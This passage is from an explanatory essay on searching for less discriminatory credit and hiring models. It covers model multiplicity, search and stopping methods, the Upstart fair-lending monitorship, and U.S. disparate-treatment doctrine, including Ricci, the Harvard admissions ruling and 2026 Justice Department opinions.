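Two participants thought their firms were being inconsistent. Every model gets worse as the economy and the applicants change, and lenders commonly let performance fall by a few percent before they retrain. The participants asked why a 5% drop is too small to matter then, but matters when it would reduce a disparity. Relman Colfax makes the same argument and thinks a court might accept it. It is a good reply to a lender that refuses to give up any performance, but it doesn't fully justify giving up 5%. A lender may put up with gradual decline, even though it loses money, because rebuilding a model is expensive, and a model that starts 5% worse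 will also decline from there.

A firm that sets its own tolerance for lost performance can make it so strict that no alternative qualifies. A regulator could prevent this by setting a fixed tolerance, but the same loss of AUC can cost one lender far more than another. A compromise is to let the firm propose its performance measure and tolerance, but require it to defend both as part of its business justification.

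### Why near-equal models exist

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a fairer model usually doesn't have to be less accurate, because many models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model rejects two of the women who would repay and classifies everyone else correctly. It approves three men and one woman, so the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.33. Another model's only errors are rejecting one man and one woman who would repay. It approves two of each, so the ratio is 1. Both models are right about eight people out of ten. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either and might deploy the first by chance.

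Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, including the random starting weights, the sample of past loans, the inputs, and how to fill in missing values. Changing any of these can produce a model with about the same accuracy but a different disparity. Developers already train many versions to find the most accurate one, so also comparing their disparities adds little work.

Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always exists". People who search for such models for lenders have a different impression. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of the same review, says that a fairer model often scores worse than the current one, because developers optimized the current model for the measure used to compare them.

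Most of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "equal". Black, Koepke and colleagues count two models as equal if their performance differs by less than a small margin ε, which serves the same purpose as the tolerance *t*. A lender that has already picked the most accurate of a thousand candidates will find no exact match among the other 999, though dozens may be within a fraction of a percent. Multiplicity therefore gives a lender many alternatives if it accepts a small loss in performance, but perhaps none otherwise.

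There is also a mathematical limit. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how good a model can be before equal selection rates necessarily make it worse. They define a firm's utility as its true positive rate minus *λ* times its false positive rate, where *λ* sets how much bad loans matter. The limit is

*U\** = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

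where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, with group 1 the higher.

In the first section's hypothetical, 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B would repay. With *λ* = 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2, or about 0.86. A lender would reach it by approving 600 good borrowers from each group and no defaulters. The lender's model approves 74% of all good borrowers and 20% of all defaulters, for a utility of 0.54. In principle, different decisions could equalize the selection rates and make the lender better off.

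This refutes a lender's claim that its disparity is mathematically unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates, but it does not show that the lender could build the better model. Only someone who knew in advance who would repay could approve exactly those 1,200 people, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable models may be unable to achieve many of the combinations their formula allows.

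### How lenders look for alternatives

Most participants in the lending interviews said their main method was drop-one analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, records its performance and disparity, puts the input back and removes the next. If the model works nearly as well without "months at current address", and the disparity shrinks, the lender may leave that input out.

Drop-one is simple to explain to an examiner, and it suits a small model whose inputs each carry different information. It works poorly when inputs overlap, because a complex model can recover much of the removed information from the remaining inputs. It also covers few of the possibilities, since a model with 30 inputs has only 30 versions with one input missing but more than a billion possible combinations of inputs. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works, but a former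 regulator said companies tended to go no further than changing variables.

A few lenders search much more widely by training thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They discard those that fall more than 1–2% short on performance and choose the fairest of the rest. This resembles the optimization above, except that the lender can only choose among models it has trained.

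Tuning for both performance and low disparity makes such a search more efficient. Developers have to choose some settings before training, such as how many tests a decision tree may apply to each applicant. Software can try many settings and use the results to choose which to try next. It is normally set up to find the best performance, but a developer can have it track disparity too. The lender can then discard any model that another beats on both measures. X, Y and Z would all survive because none of them beats another on both AUC and disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues consider it "practically trivial" to add disparity to this kind of tuning.

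Adversarial training changes how each model learns. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict applicants' groups from the first model's scores. The first model is trained to predict repayment while raising the adversary's error. It minimizes *L(w)* − *λA(w)*, where *L(w)* is its own error, *A(w)* is the adversary's, and *λ* sets the weight given to the adversary's error. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores contain little information about group membership, and selection rates will be similar at any threshold. An engineer who had used a version of this technique at a lender said it was "way more impactful" than drop-one. Many lenders avoid such methods because they fear that using group data in training is disparate treatment.

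The interviews can't show how many lenders use each method or how much each reduced disparities, because Black and colleagues did not have the lenders' results.

If a disparity remains and the lender still wants to use the model, its staff often write a business justification memo for regulators. According to one participant, the memo describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the tests. It also reports whether the lender found viable alternatives and, if so, why it did or didn't adopt them. Some lenders justify the disparity by citing the profit they would otherwise lose. Others say their inputs are standard in the industry, or that a group with lower average credit scores has also defaulted more often.

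A memo gives an examiner something to check, but it can describe only the alternatives the lender looked for. A lender that dropped 30 inputs one at a time and a lender that trained 5,000 models can both truthfully write that they found no viable alternative, but the first lender's finding is much weaker evidence that none exists.

### How much searching is enough

Critics worry that these searches have no natural end, since the next model might always be fairer. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it reliably in a reasonable time for large problems. But they also show that a firm with full knowledge of its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a firm that gets close enough would be safe from a plaintiff who used more computing power to find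 a slightly fairer model. Real firms have only samples of applicants, so the proof does not guarantee them the same result.

For simple models, a computer can sometimes determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, study linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They turn the business need into limits on the false positive and false negative rates, then use mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The method either returns a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within those limits. Gillis and colleagues found, using real consumer finance data, that models can discriminate unnecessarily in many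 common situations.

A definite finding that no less discriminatory alternative exists would be very useful to a lender in court. But the finding applies only to linear models and to the dataset the lender searched, so a plaintiff could still propose a different type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing types of model as well as searching within one, and demonstrates this with mortgage lending.

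Laufer and colleagues tested a cruder method that works for any type of model. They retrained each model many times on random samples of the same data or with different random seeds, chose the version with the smallest disparity on a second set of data, and measured that version's performance and disparity on a third. On census data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, choosing among 100 decision trees reduced the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points compared with the average tree. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap shrank by about 1 point or less, but utility rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points and utility fell. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the method made no reliable difference.

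These gains are modest, and they come from changing only the randomness in training. They show that a firm can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, but not that retraining alone will fix a large one.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop retraining. The firm states in advance what it costs to train one more model, *c*, and what a unit of reduced disparity is worth, *b*. It stops when the expected reduction from the next model is no more than *c*/*b*. If a model costs $500 to train and the firm values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000, it stops when the next model is expected to reduce disparity by 0.05 points or less. The firm can't know the expected reduction exactly, so the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that is very likely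 to hold.

In tests on public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gains became tiny after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The search therefore need not be endless, at least when it consists of retraining. A lender that trains 5,000 copies of one design has probably wasted its effort and should have tried other inputs or other types of model. The rule also requires someone to decide how much reducing discrimination is worth. A firm that sets this value, *b*, low can stop almost at once and still have a valid certificate.

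### Whether a firm has to search

Under the usual reading of the doctrine, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a firm should have to show that it made a reasonable search before it deployed a model with a disparate impact. Their main argument is that a firm can hardly claim "necessity" for a model if reasonable effort would have turned up another that is just as accurate and less discriminatory. They add that the firm has the data, staff and software, which a rejected applicant lacks.

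They also find support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose with less racial impact. In 1975, the Supreme Court said that the plaintiff must prove there is an alternative, but only in passing. Under the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, an employer should still look for alternatives when it validates a test. As late as 2006, an appeals court treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

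This history makes the proposal plausible, but the proposal is not settled law. When Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, it made alternatives a separate route to liability, which the plaintiff must prove. In 2013 the housing department also put the burden on plaintiffs, because it thought neither side should have to prove a negative. Black, Koepke and colleagues' version partly avoids that objection because the firm would have to prove only that it searched reasonably. A plaintiff could still win by finding a good model that the firm's search had missed.

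They suggest several tests of reasonableness. A firm should make any change that pays for itself, such as collecting new data that improves accuracy and reduces the disparity. It should use methods that research has shown to work, and spend more when the disparity is severe. It should not be allowed to reject an alternative on the grounds that it has already spent money on its current model.

A duty to search would also change how a firm's records could be used in court. If a firm found a less discriminatory model and rejected it, Black, Koepke and colleagues would let a plaintiff use that as evidence. Laufer and colleagues show why courts should treat such evidence carefully. In their experiment with resampled random forests on the census data, the model that looked fairest when the researchers chose it was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. An honest search will often reject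 a model that later proves fairer, so a court would need to consider what the firm could have known when it chose.

Plaintiffs who search after the fact have the opposite advantage. Laufer and colleagues point out that, with enough freedom, anyone can construct a model that looks perfect on existing data. It could approve exactly the past borrowers who repaid and every applicant in the newer data, giving perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for future applicants. Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data they set aside, but by the time of a lawsuit the plaintiff may have seen all the data.

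Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected future performance. A court would have to find it reasonable to project that the alternative will be at least as accurate as the firm's model and have a significantly smaller disparity. They would be more suspicious of a complex neural network than of a small change to the firm's own model. Their definition makes sense, but a judge still has to decide what is reasonable, a judgment that optimization was supposed to make unnecessary.

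### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of such a dispute concerns Upstart, an online platform whose model prices and approves loans for banks and investors. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let Relman Colfax examine its model as monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but did not define that phrase.

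Relman Colfax found that Black applicants' adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, the threshold below which it looked for alternatives. With its technical partners, it then tried many combinations of inputs and settings. It measured performance by Upstart's error score, which is lower when the model better predicts both default and early repayment.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, had to decide how much worse an alternative model's error could be. Upstart tested its model on five batches of past loans and averaged the results. Relman Colfax estimated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a similar test would give a result within 10 points of it. Upstart had been willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher would also serve Upstart's needs.

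Two candidates stood out:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' adverse impact ratio | Improved | Improved more, to at least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, which was about as good as the current model at predicting default alone. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor instead recommended applying the same method to future versions.

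Upstart rejected the 10-point range. It compares two models' errors on each batch of loans. Suppose the current model's errors on five batches are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every batch. The current model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would see that the alternative was worse on all five batches.

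Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate, because it removes the variation between easy and hard batches. But a difference can be real and too small to matter. The monitor, Relman Colfax, tried to show this by training simplified versions of the models on older loans. The fairer version was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This result is at most suggestive, because Relman Colfax had used some of the later data to choose the fairer version's inputs, which may have helped that version.

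The monitor's range is also an odd measure of what matters to a business, because it shrinks as a lender runs more tests, while the lender's need for accuracy stays the same. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 batches instead of 5 would roughly halve the range, to about 5 points, though it thought that figure too narrow. Model 2 would only just have qualified under the smaller range.

Profit is a more direct measure, and a 3.6% loss is not obviously trivial. The monitor gave this figure less weight because the calculation assumed the current model's predictions were correct and left out good borrowers whom the model turned away. The loss would have fallen on Upstart's partners, while Upstart would have earned more fees from the extra loans. Upstart replied that it depends on those partners' money and that they are very sensitive to accuracy.

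By the final report in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations from its monitor, Relman Colfax, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. It had also built its own adversarial method but, citing the cost, planned to use it for approval disparities mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The two sides never agreed on how much performance an alternative could lose. The monitor warned that even an elaborate testing program risks becoming "window-dressing" if a lender insists on no loss.

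Black, Koepke and colleagues see the episode as support for a duty to search. The monitor had Upstart's cooperation and access to its data, but still took almost two years to identify alternatives to a model that Upstart had by then replaced. A plaintiff would have had to do the same work while the company resisted. But a duty to search would not have ended this dispute, because both sides were willing to search and disagreed about which results counted.

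## Whether a firm may use race or sex to reduce a disparity

Adversarial training, the method Upstart built for itself, requires data on borrowers' race or sex during training. A lender has a legal duty to look at how groups fare so that it can find and reduce a disparate impact, but it also has a duty not to treat anyone worse because of race or sex, which would be disparate treatment. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) examines whether an employer may let a model use race to counteract the disparity the model would otherwise produce, and finds no clear answer. Many lenders avoid the question by keeping race and sex out of their models and away from the people who build them.

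### How the ban becomes a rule about inputs

A model has no motives to investigate, so lenders apply the ban on disparate treatment by reviewing the model's inputs. People in the industry described two kinds of check to Black and colleagues. Staff read through the inputs to look for protected characteristics and to judge whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. An applicant's debts clearly do, but the brand of her phone would need an explanation. Staff also run a statistical test for proxies, which flags any input highly correlated with a protected characteristic.

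A former regulator said that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. A green input has a clear and defensible relationship to credit, a yellow one needs more analysis, and a red one may not go into a model. Lenders can't sort inputs into these lists by correlation alone. Income is correlated with race in the United States, but a lender that ignored income couldn't tell whether a borrower could afford the loan.

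Testing inputs one at a time can also miss how well they predict an applicant's group together. Suppose a population is split evenly between two groups, and each of eleven inputs predicts an applicant's group correctly 70% of the time. None is a very strong proxy, but if their errors are independent, the majority prediction is right 92% of the time. Real inputs overlap, so each one adds less than this, but a real model may have hundreds of them.

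### Why removing the characteristic leaves the disparity

*Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (Harned and Wallach, 2020) describes a hiring system that Xerox bought from a vendor called Evolv in 2012. The system predicted how long applicants would stay in the job. It had no data on race, but one of its best predictors was the distance from an applicant's home to the office. Xerox realized that distance could stand in for race and withheld the distance data too. Other data can also stand in for sex. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, Amazon's résumé-screening model learned that the company had hired very few engineers from women's colleges and marked down applications that mentioned one.

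For example, suppose an employer has records of 200 past employees. Its managers treated Black employees badly, so fewer of them stayed for a year, wherever they lived.

| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lived within five miles | 80 | 30 |
| Lived farther away | 20 | 70 |
| Stayed a year, at either distance | 80% | 40% |

A model that can use race gives every White applicant a score of 80 and every Black applicant a score of 40, so with a threshold of 60 it selects all the White applicants and none of the Black ones. The employer then deletes race and retrains the model on distance alone. Of the 110 employees who lived nearby, 76 (69%) stayed, compared with 44 (49%) of the 90 who lived farther away, so the new model selects everyone who lives nearby. If applicants resemble past employees, it selects 80% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an adverse impact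 ratio of 0.38.

In this example, distance has no effect on whether people stay. It predicts who stays only because it reveals race, and the employer can discover this only by analyzing the data with race included. Dropping distance, as Xerox did, would solve the problem here. A real model would usually have other inputs that partly reveal race, and many would also carry legitimate information. If long commutes did make people quit, some of the disparity would remain after the employer accounted for race, and the employer would have to justify it.

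*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model learns from where applicants shop and bank. These habits predict default partly because of segregation and differences in inherited wealth. According to the paper, this problem will probably grow as firms train models on images, audio and video, which can reveal race in ways nobody has listed.

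### Keeping model builders away from group data

Lenders often have one group, the "first line," build models and another, the "second line," test them for discrimination. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that only the second line could see demographic data. One engineer explained that lenders didn't want anybody putting race or ethnicity in a model.

At some lenders, the builders can't see the test results either. An engineer said that when a model did badly in the disparate impact analysis, its builders "would just be told to change the model" and wouldn't know what to change. If the model has 30 inputs, they have to guess which ones matter, rebuild it and send it back to the testing team, a process the engineer described as inefficient.

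This arrangement may have been tolerable when models were small and easy to rebuild, but participants called it a serious obstacle for larger ones. One participant said it effectively requires two complete modeling teams. A lawyer said it takes a lot of time to explain a model well enough for another team to test it, and that ideally the builders would test for bias as they worked.

Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. In one version, the builders finish the best-performing model they can, "draw a line", and only then analyze its disparities, so the lender needs only one team. Another lender lets builders run an automated bias estimator a limited number of times. The estimator gives some information about a model's disparities without showing anyone's race. The lender's lawyer worried that a builder who ran it 150 times would have "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic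 information".

Suppose a builder changes a model so that it approves 100 more people from one ZIP code, and the estimator shows that the gap between Black and White applicants has shrunk. The builder then knows that the ZIP code's applicants are disproportionately Black. By repeating this for 150 ZIP codes, the builder could make a rough racial map and put it into the model. But a legitimate search for a fairer model also takes many runs, so the limit on runs restricts both uses.

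Participants thought regulators had generally found these procedures acceptable. Firms were reluctant to change them without explicit permission, and one participant said regulators "haven't fully signed off" on many of the newer methods. An engineer who wanted to improve a lender's methods also found the fair lending staff defensive, because admitting that a procedure could be better makes it hard to maintain that it already does everything the law requires.

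Black and colleagues think lenders overestimate the legal risk. If they are right, separating the teams makes models less fair for little legal benefit. Whether Black and colleagues are right depends partly on two Supreme Court decisions, neither of which involved a model.

### Ricci and the Harvard ruling

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of White candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. A group of White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city had committed disparate treatment.

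The Court held that an employer may take a race-based step like this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low ratio wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. A firm that reacts to the four-fifths rule alone, without examining its justification or its alternatives, therefore has a weak defense.

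The Court also wrote in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer a fair opportunity to people of every race. An employer that compares several models before using any of them seems to be doing that. An employer that scores its applicants, dislikes the result and rescores them with another model looks much more like New Haven. Banks and colleagues also note that courts could limit *Ricci* to its circumstances, since many candidates had spent months preparing for the exams. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) distinguishes abandoning a discriminatory process from adopting a new one. The two decisions have to meet different legal requirements, which gives firms some flexibility.

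The other decision is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions. The universities had considered each applicant's race, so the ruling most clearly threatens a model that raises or lowers a score because of the applicant's race. The decision rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, and on Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Title VII binds private employers instead, but Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that its language is similar to Title VI's.

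Before the Harvard ruling, *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warned that courts would probably treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". The admissions cases had required individual consideration of each applicant and rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, and a model consists largely of numerical weights. Ho and Xiang suggested that fairness methods might instead be defended under the government contracting cases, which had long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences. The Court has since emphasized that governments may use race only to remedy specific, identified discrimination, so few firms could rely on that argument now.

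### Separate thresholds and separate tracks

The legal risk of a method for reducing a disparity depends on how the method uses group data. Setting a separate threshold for each group is the riskiest. The hypothetical lender that approves group A at 80 and group B at 70 will reject a member of group A who scores 75, but would have approved her if she were in group B. If the groups are races or sexes, she has a very strong claim of disparate treatment. An employer that used separate thresholds would have little defense, because of the 1991 ban on different cutoffs.

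The best defense of separate thresholds is that the same score may predict different outcomes in each group. If people in group B who score 70 repay as often as people in group A who score 80, a lender that sets the cutoffs at 70 and 80 applies the same standard of risk to both groups. This is a good statistical argument, but the ban on separate thresholds in employment makes no exception for it.

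Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes separate thresholds for different groups from separate tracks within an algorithm, where a model uses group membership to decide how to interpret other information. For example, on-time rent payments might be more informative about people with thin credit files, so a model could give rent more weight in a group where thin files are common. Hellman argues that a racial classification is not always disparate treatment. In her view, the common belief that the law forbids every such classification stops designers from making algorithms as fair and accurate as they could be.

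Separate tracks, unlike separate thresholds, could improve accuracy for both groups. But an applicant's race would still affect her score, and she could ask a court to consider what her score would have been on the other track. Lenders would also need to know each applicant's race when deciding, and outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask. Inferring race from an applicant's surname and address to assign her to a track would be hard to defend.

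### Group data in training

A firm can instead use group data to train a model that does not take an applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision. Harned and Wallach call this partial blinding. They consider it a "Goldilocks" solution because complete blinding seems to satisfy Title VII but leaves proxies in place, while a model that uses applicants' race appears to violate the statute. Partial blinding lets the firm address proxies without letting any applicant's race affect her own result. Harned and Wallach compare it to auditing, in which the law already allows firms to look at race.

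The employer in the distance example could do this by training its model on both race and distance. In the trained model, race would predict who stays and distance would add nothing. When scoring new applicants, the employer would enter the same average value for everyone's race. Everyone would then score 60, and distance would no longer serve as a proxy for race. The employer would also learn that its records give it no reason to prefer people who live nearby.

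Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues more broadly that lawyers who defend these methods as affirmative action concede that they discriminate against White people, and so have to meet a heavy burden of justification. She would first ask whether taking account of race in this way is discrimination, and argues that often it isn't. She reasons that people make a model by choosing the data, the inputs and the target, so it doesn't neutrally discover who deserves a job, and an applicant isn't entitled to the version that existed before somebody checked it for bias.

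Many models perform about equally well, which supports Kim's argument. If a random starting weight decided which of two equally accurate models an employer deployed, a man who would have been hired under the other model can't easily claim that it was the correct standard. Her argument is weaker when the original model was more accurate.

The main objection is that race still shaped the weights that determine everyone's result. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics directly when building a model, even to reduce discrimination. They see the ban on basing decisions on race as covering all of model development.

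Using group data in training to remove the influence of race from an input is easier to defend than using it to reward an input because it indicates race. Suppose the employer trains a model only on how far away applicants live, but adds a penalty for any gap between the groups. The model can shrink the gap by giving extra credit to people who live far away, because more of the Black applicants do. Race is not an input to the model, but distance is now a deliberate proxy for it. Black applicants who live nearby would also lose out.

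### Group data only to choose among finished models

Lenders seem most comfortable with the most limited use of group data. They train many models without it, measure each model's disparity, and pick one to apply to every applicant. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the legal and compliance staff approved the approach because it kept the data at "arm's length" from the models.

The passage in *Ricci* on designing a test supports this method, and so does the structure of Title VII. An employer is liable if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one were also illegal.

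But the method still carries legal risk. If an employer chooses between two equally accurate models and picks the one that selects fewer women because it wants fewer women, that is intentional discrimination, even though the model does not use sex as an input. A judge who believes the law must treat all groups alike will ask why picking the other model to hire more women and fewer men is any different. One reply is that a rule of choosing the model with the smallest gap does not favor women, because it would help men whenever men were behind.

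Banks and colleagues doubt that the current Supreme Court would accept such distinctions. They describe an employer that finds a racial gap and either retrains its model on reweighted data or switches to a model with a smaller gap and lower accuracy. They write that a court could view either step as racial discrimination under the reasoning of *Ricci*, though they do not think it should. Giving up accuracy adds to the risk because it makes race look more like the employer's real reason.

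Choosing among models can also resemble training. The same engineer's firm used demographic data as a reward in its search, so the results for one batch of models influenced which settings it tried next. After enough rounds, this has much the same effect as a penalty in the training formula. The lawyers' arm's-length distinction is much less clear when software compares thousands of models than when a firm compares ten.

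Under the Constitution, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose, to government classifications by race and a somewhat less demanding test to those by sex. This difference helps a private employer very little, because Title VII forbids race and sex discrimination in the same words. A federal appeals court has also applied *Ricci* to sex.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

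Most of this debate assumed that disparate impact law was valid and asked how far firms could go to comply with it. In June 2026 the Justice Department questioned that assumption. Its Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law, and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had asked it whether the disparate impact rules, as the agency applied them, were constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) answers that they are not. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

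1. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. If employers face liability for such impacts regardless of their likely intent, they will protect themselves by making decisions based on race.
3. An employer that changes a neutral practice to alter the racial balance intentionally discriminates against the people who lose out.
4. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, or to pressure private employers into doing so.
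5. Disparate impact liability is therefore constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

New Haven is the office's main example for the second step. The city risked a lawsuit if it kept the exam results, and it lost one for discarding them. The last step relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision about voting districts. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results. The Court still held that the act imposes liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants to read Title VII similarly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, interprets the opinion as a call for the Court to update *Griggs*.

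The third step matters most for fair machine learning, and it has the weakest support in existing law. If it is right, even choosing among finished models could be illegal. The office cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about a school's admissions policy. As Banks and colleagues point out, the Court itself has not held that aiming to change a racial balance makes a neutral policy discriminatory.

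### The three proposed corrections

The Office of Legal Counsel proposes three changes that it says would make Title VII constitutional. Each concerns one part of a disparate impact case: the employer's justification, the cause of the disparity, or the alternative.

To justify a practice, an employer would have to show only that it is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Almost any model that predicts something useful would then be easy to defend. This standard is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which Duke Power lost over requirements of this kind. The office answers that the company's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without overturning the finding that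 it had not intended to discriminate.

The office also rejects the 1978 guidelines' rules for validating a test. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that a test predicts job performance, and argues that this burden pushes employers toward race-based decisions instead. The complaint about complexity is fair, but a simpler form of validation would address it without presuming that tests are job-related.

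A plaintiff would have to show that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity, and to allege supporting facts at the start of the lawsuit. Part of this requirement is already law. If courts applied it strictly, people rejected by a model would find it very hard to meet, because they rarely know how the model scored anyone else. An employer could also argue that unequal schools, rather than its model, caused the gap, though that argument failed for Duke Power.

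The plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative practice is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer would win. The search for a less discriminatory algorithm would then matter only if it found a model with practically no disadvantages. Model Y in the earlier example might fail because of its tiny loss of AUC, and the fairer Upstart model would very likely have failed because it lowered expected profit.

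This correction has its own legal weakness. The office relies on *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, including in cost, but Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The office could instead cite the 1988 opinion that *Wards Cove* quoted, but only four justices joined the quoted part.

Three days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued a second opinion that affects lenders more directly. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the statute covers only intentional discrimination, because its text focuses on the lender's state of mind. A lender that accepted this view would have less reason under the statute to measure its disparities, but just as much reason to keep group data from its model builders. Mortgage lenders would still face disparate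 impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

### The replies to the opinion

Law professors Pauline Kim, who wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms*, and Olatunde Johnson argue in a November 2026 reply that the office mischaracterizes how a disparate impact case works (Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Title VII does not demand racial proportionality, because a disparity is only the first thing a plaintiff has to show. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the same point in its guide to the opinion, *What You Need to Know* (2026).

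The office's best response is that employers act on the fear of a lawsuit as well as on the final legal test. A company that can't afford years of litigation might adjust its numbers even if it would have won. Kim and Johnson object that the office offers no evidence that employers behave this way.

Black and colleagues' interviews with lenders provide some evidence on whether disparate-impact liability drives firms to racial quotas, and most of it suggests that it does not. Lenders have had to worry about disparate impact for decades, with examiners checking their work. Yet interviewees described firms that hid demographic data from model builders, avoided methods that used race in training, and refused to accept tiny losses of performance to reduce a disparity. This evidence is limited, because lenders are not employers and their staff would be unlikely to admit to quotas. Meta's settlement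 is closer to what the office fears, since the government agreed to numerical targets for the racial makeup of ad audiences.

Kim and Johnson also rely on the text of Title VII, which has expressly included the disparate impact standard since 1991. They argue that the standard does not conflict with equal protection and that Congress had the power to enact it under both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. The National Women's Law Center adds that *Callais* is a poor guide to employment law because it concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment. Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind courts, so employers that follow this one could still lose a lawsuit.

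These are strong arguments about current law, but the Supreme Court may not follow them. Banks and colleagues agree that the opinion can't displace *Griggs* or the 1991 statute. But they observe that the Voting Rights Act contained perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has given to consider racial effects, and the Court narrowed it anyway. In June 2026, the Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

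The two sides disagree most deeply about what counts as a race-based decision. Kim argues that a firm that checks a model for bias and corrects it may not have discriminated against anybody. The Office of Legal Counsel considers it discrimination to change a neutral practice in order to alter its racial results, even if the new practice applies equally to everyone. On that view, even some of the cautious steps that lenders now take to avoid disparate treatment could count as discrimination. Xerox, for example, stopped using commuting distance because it correlated with race. The company could say that it was only removing a proxy, but it would have to persuade a court that it wasn't trying to change whom it hired.

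## How European discrimination law differs as a guide to design

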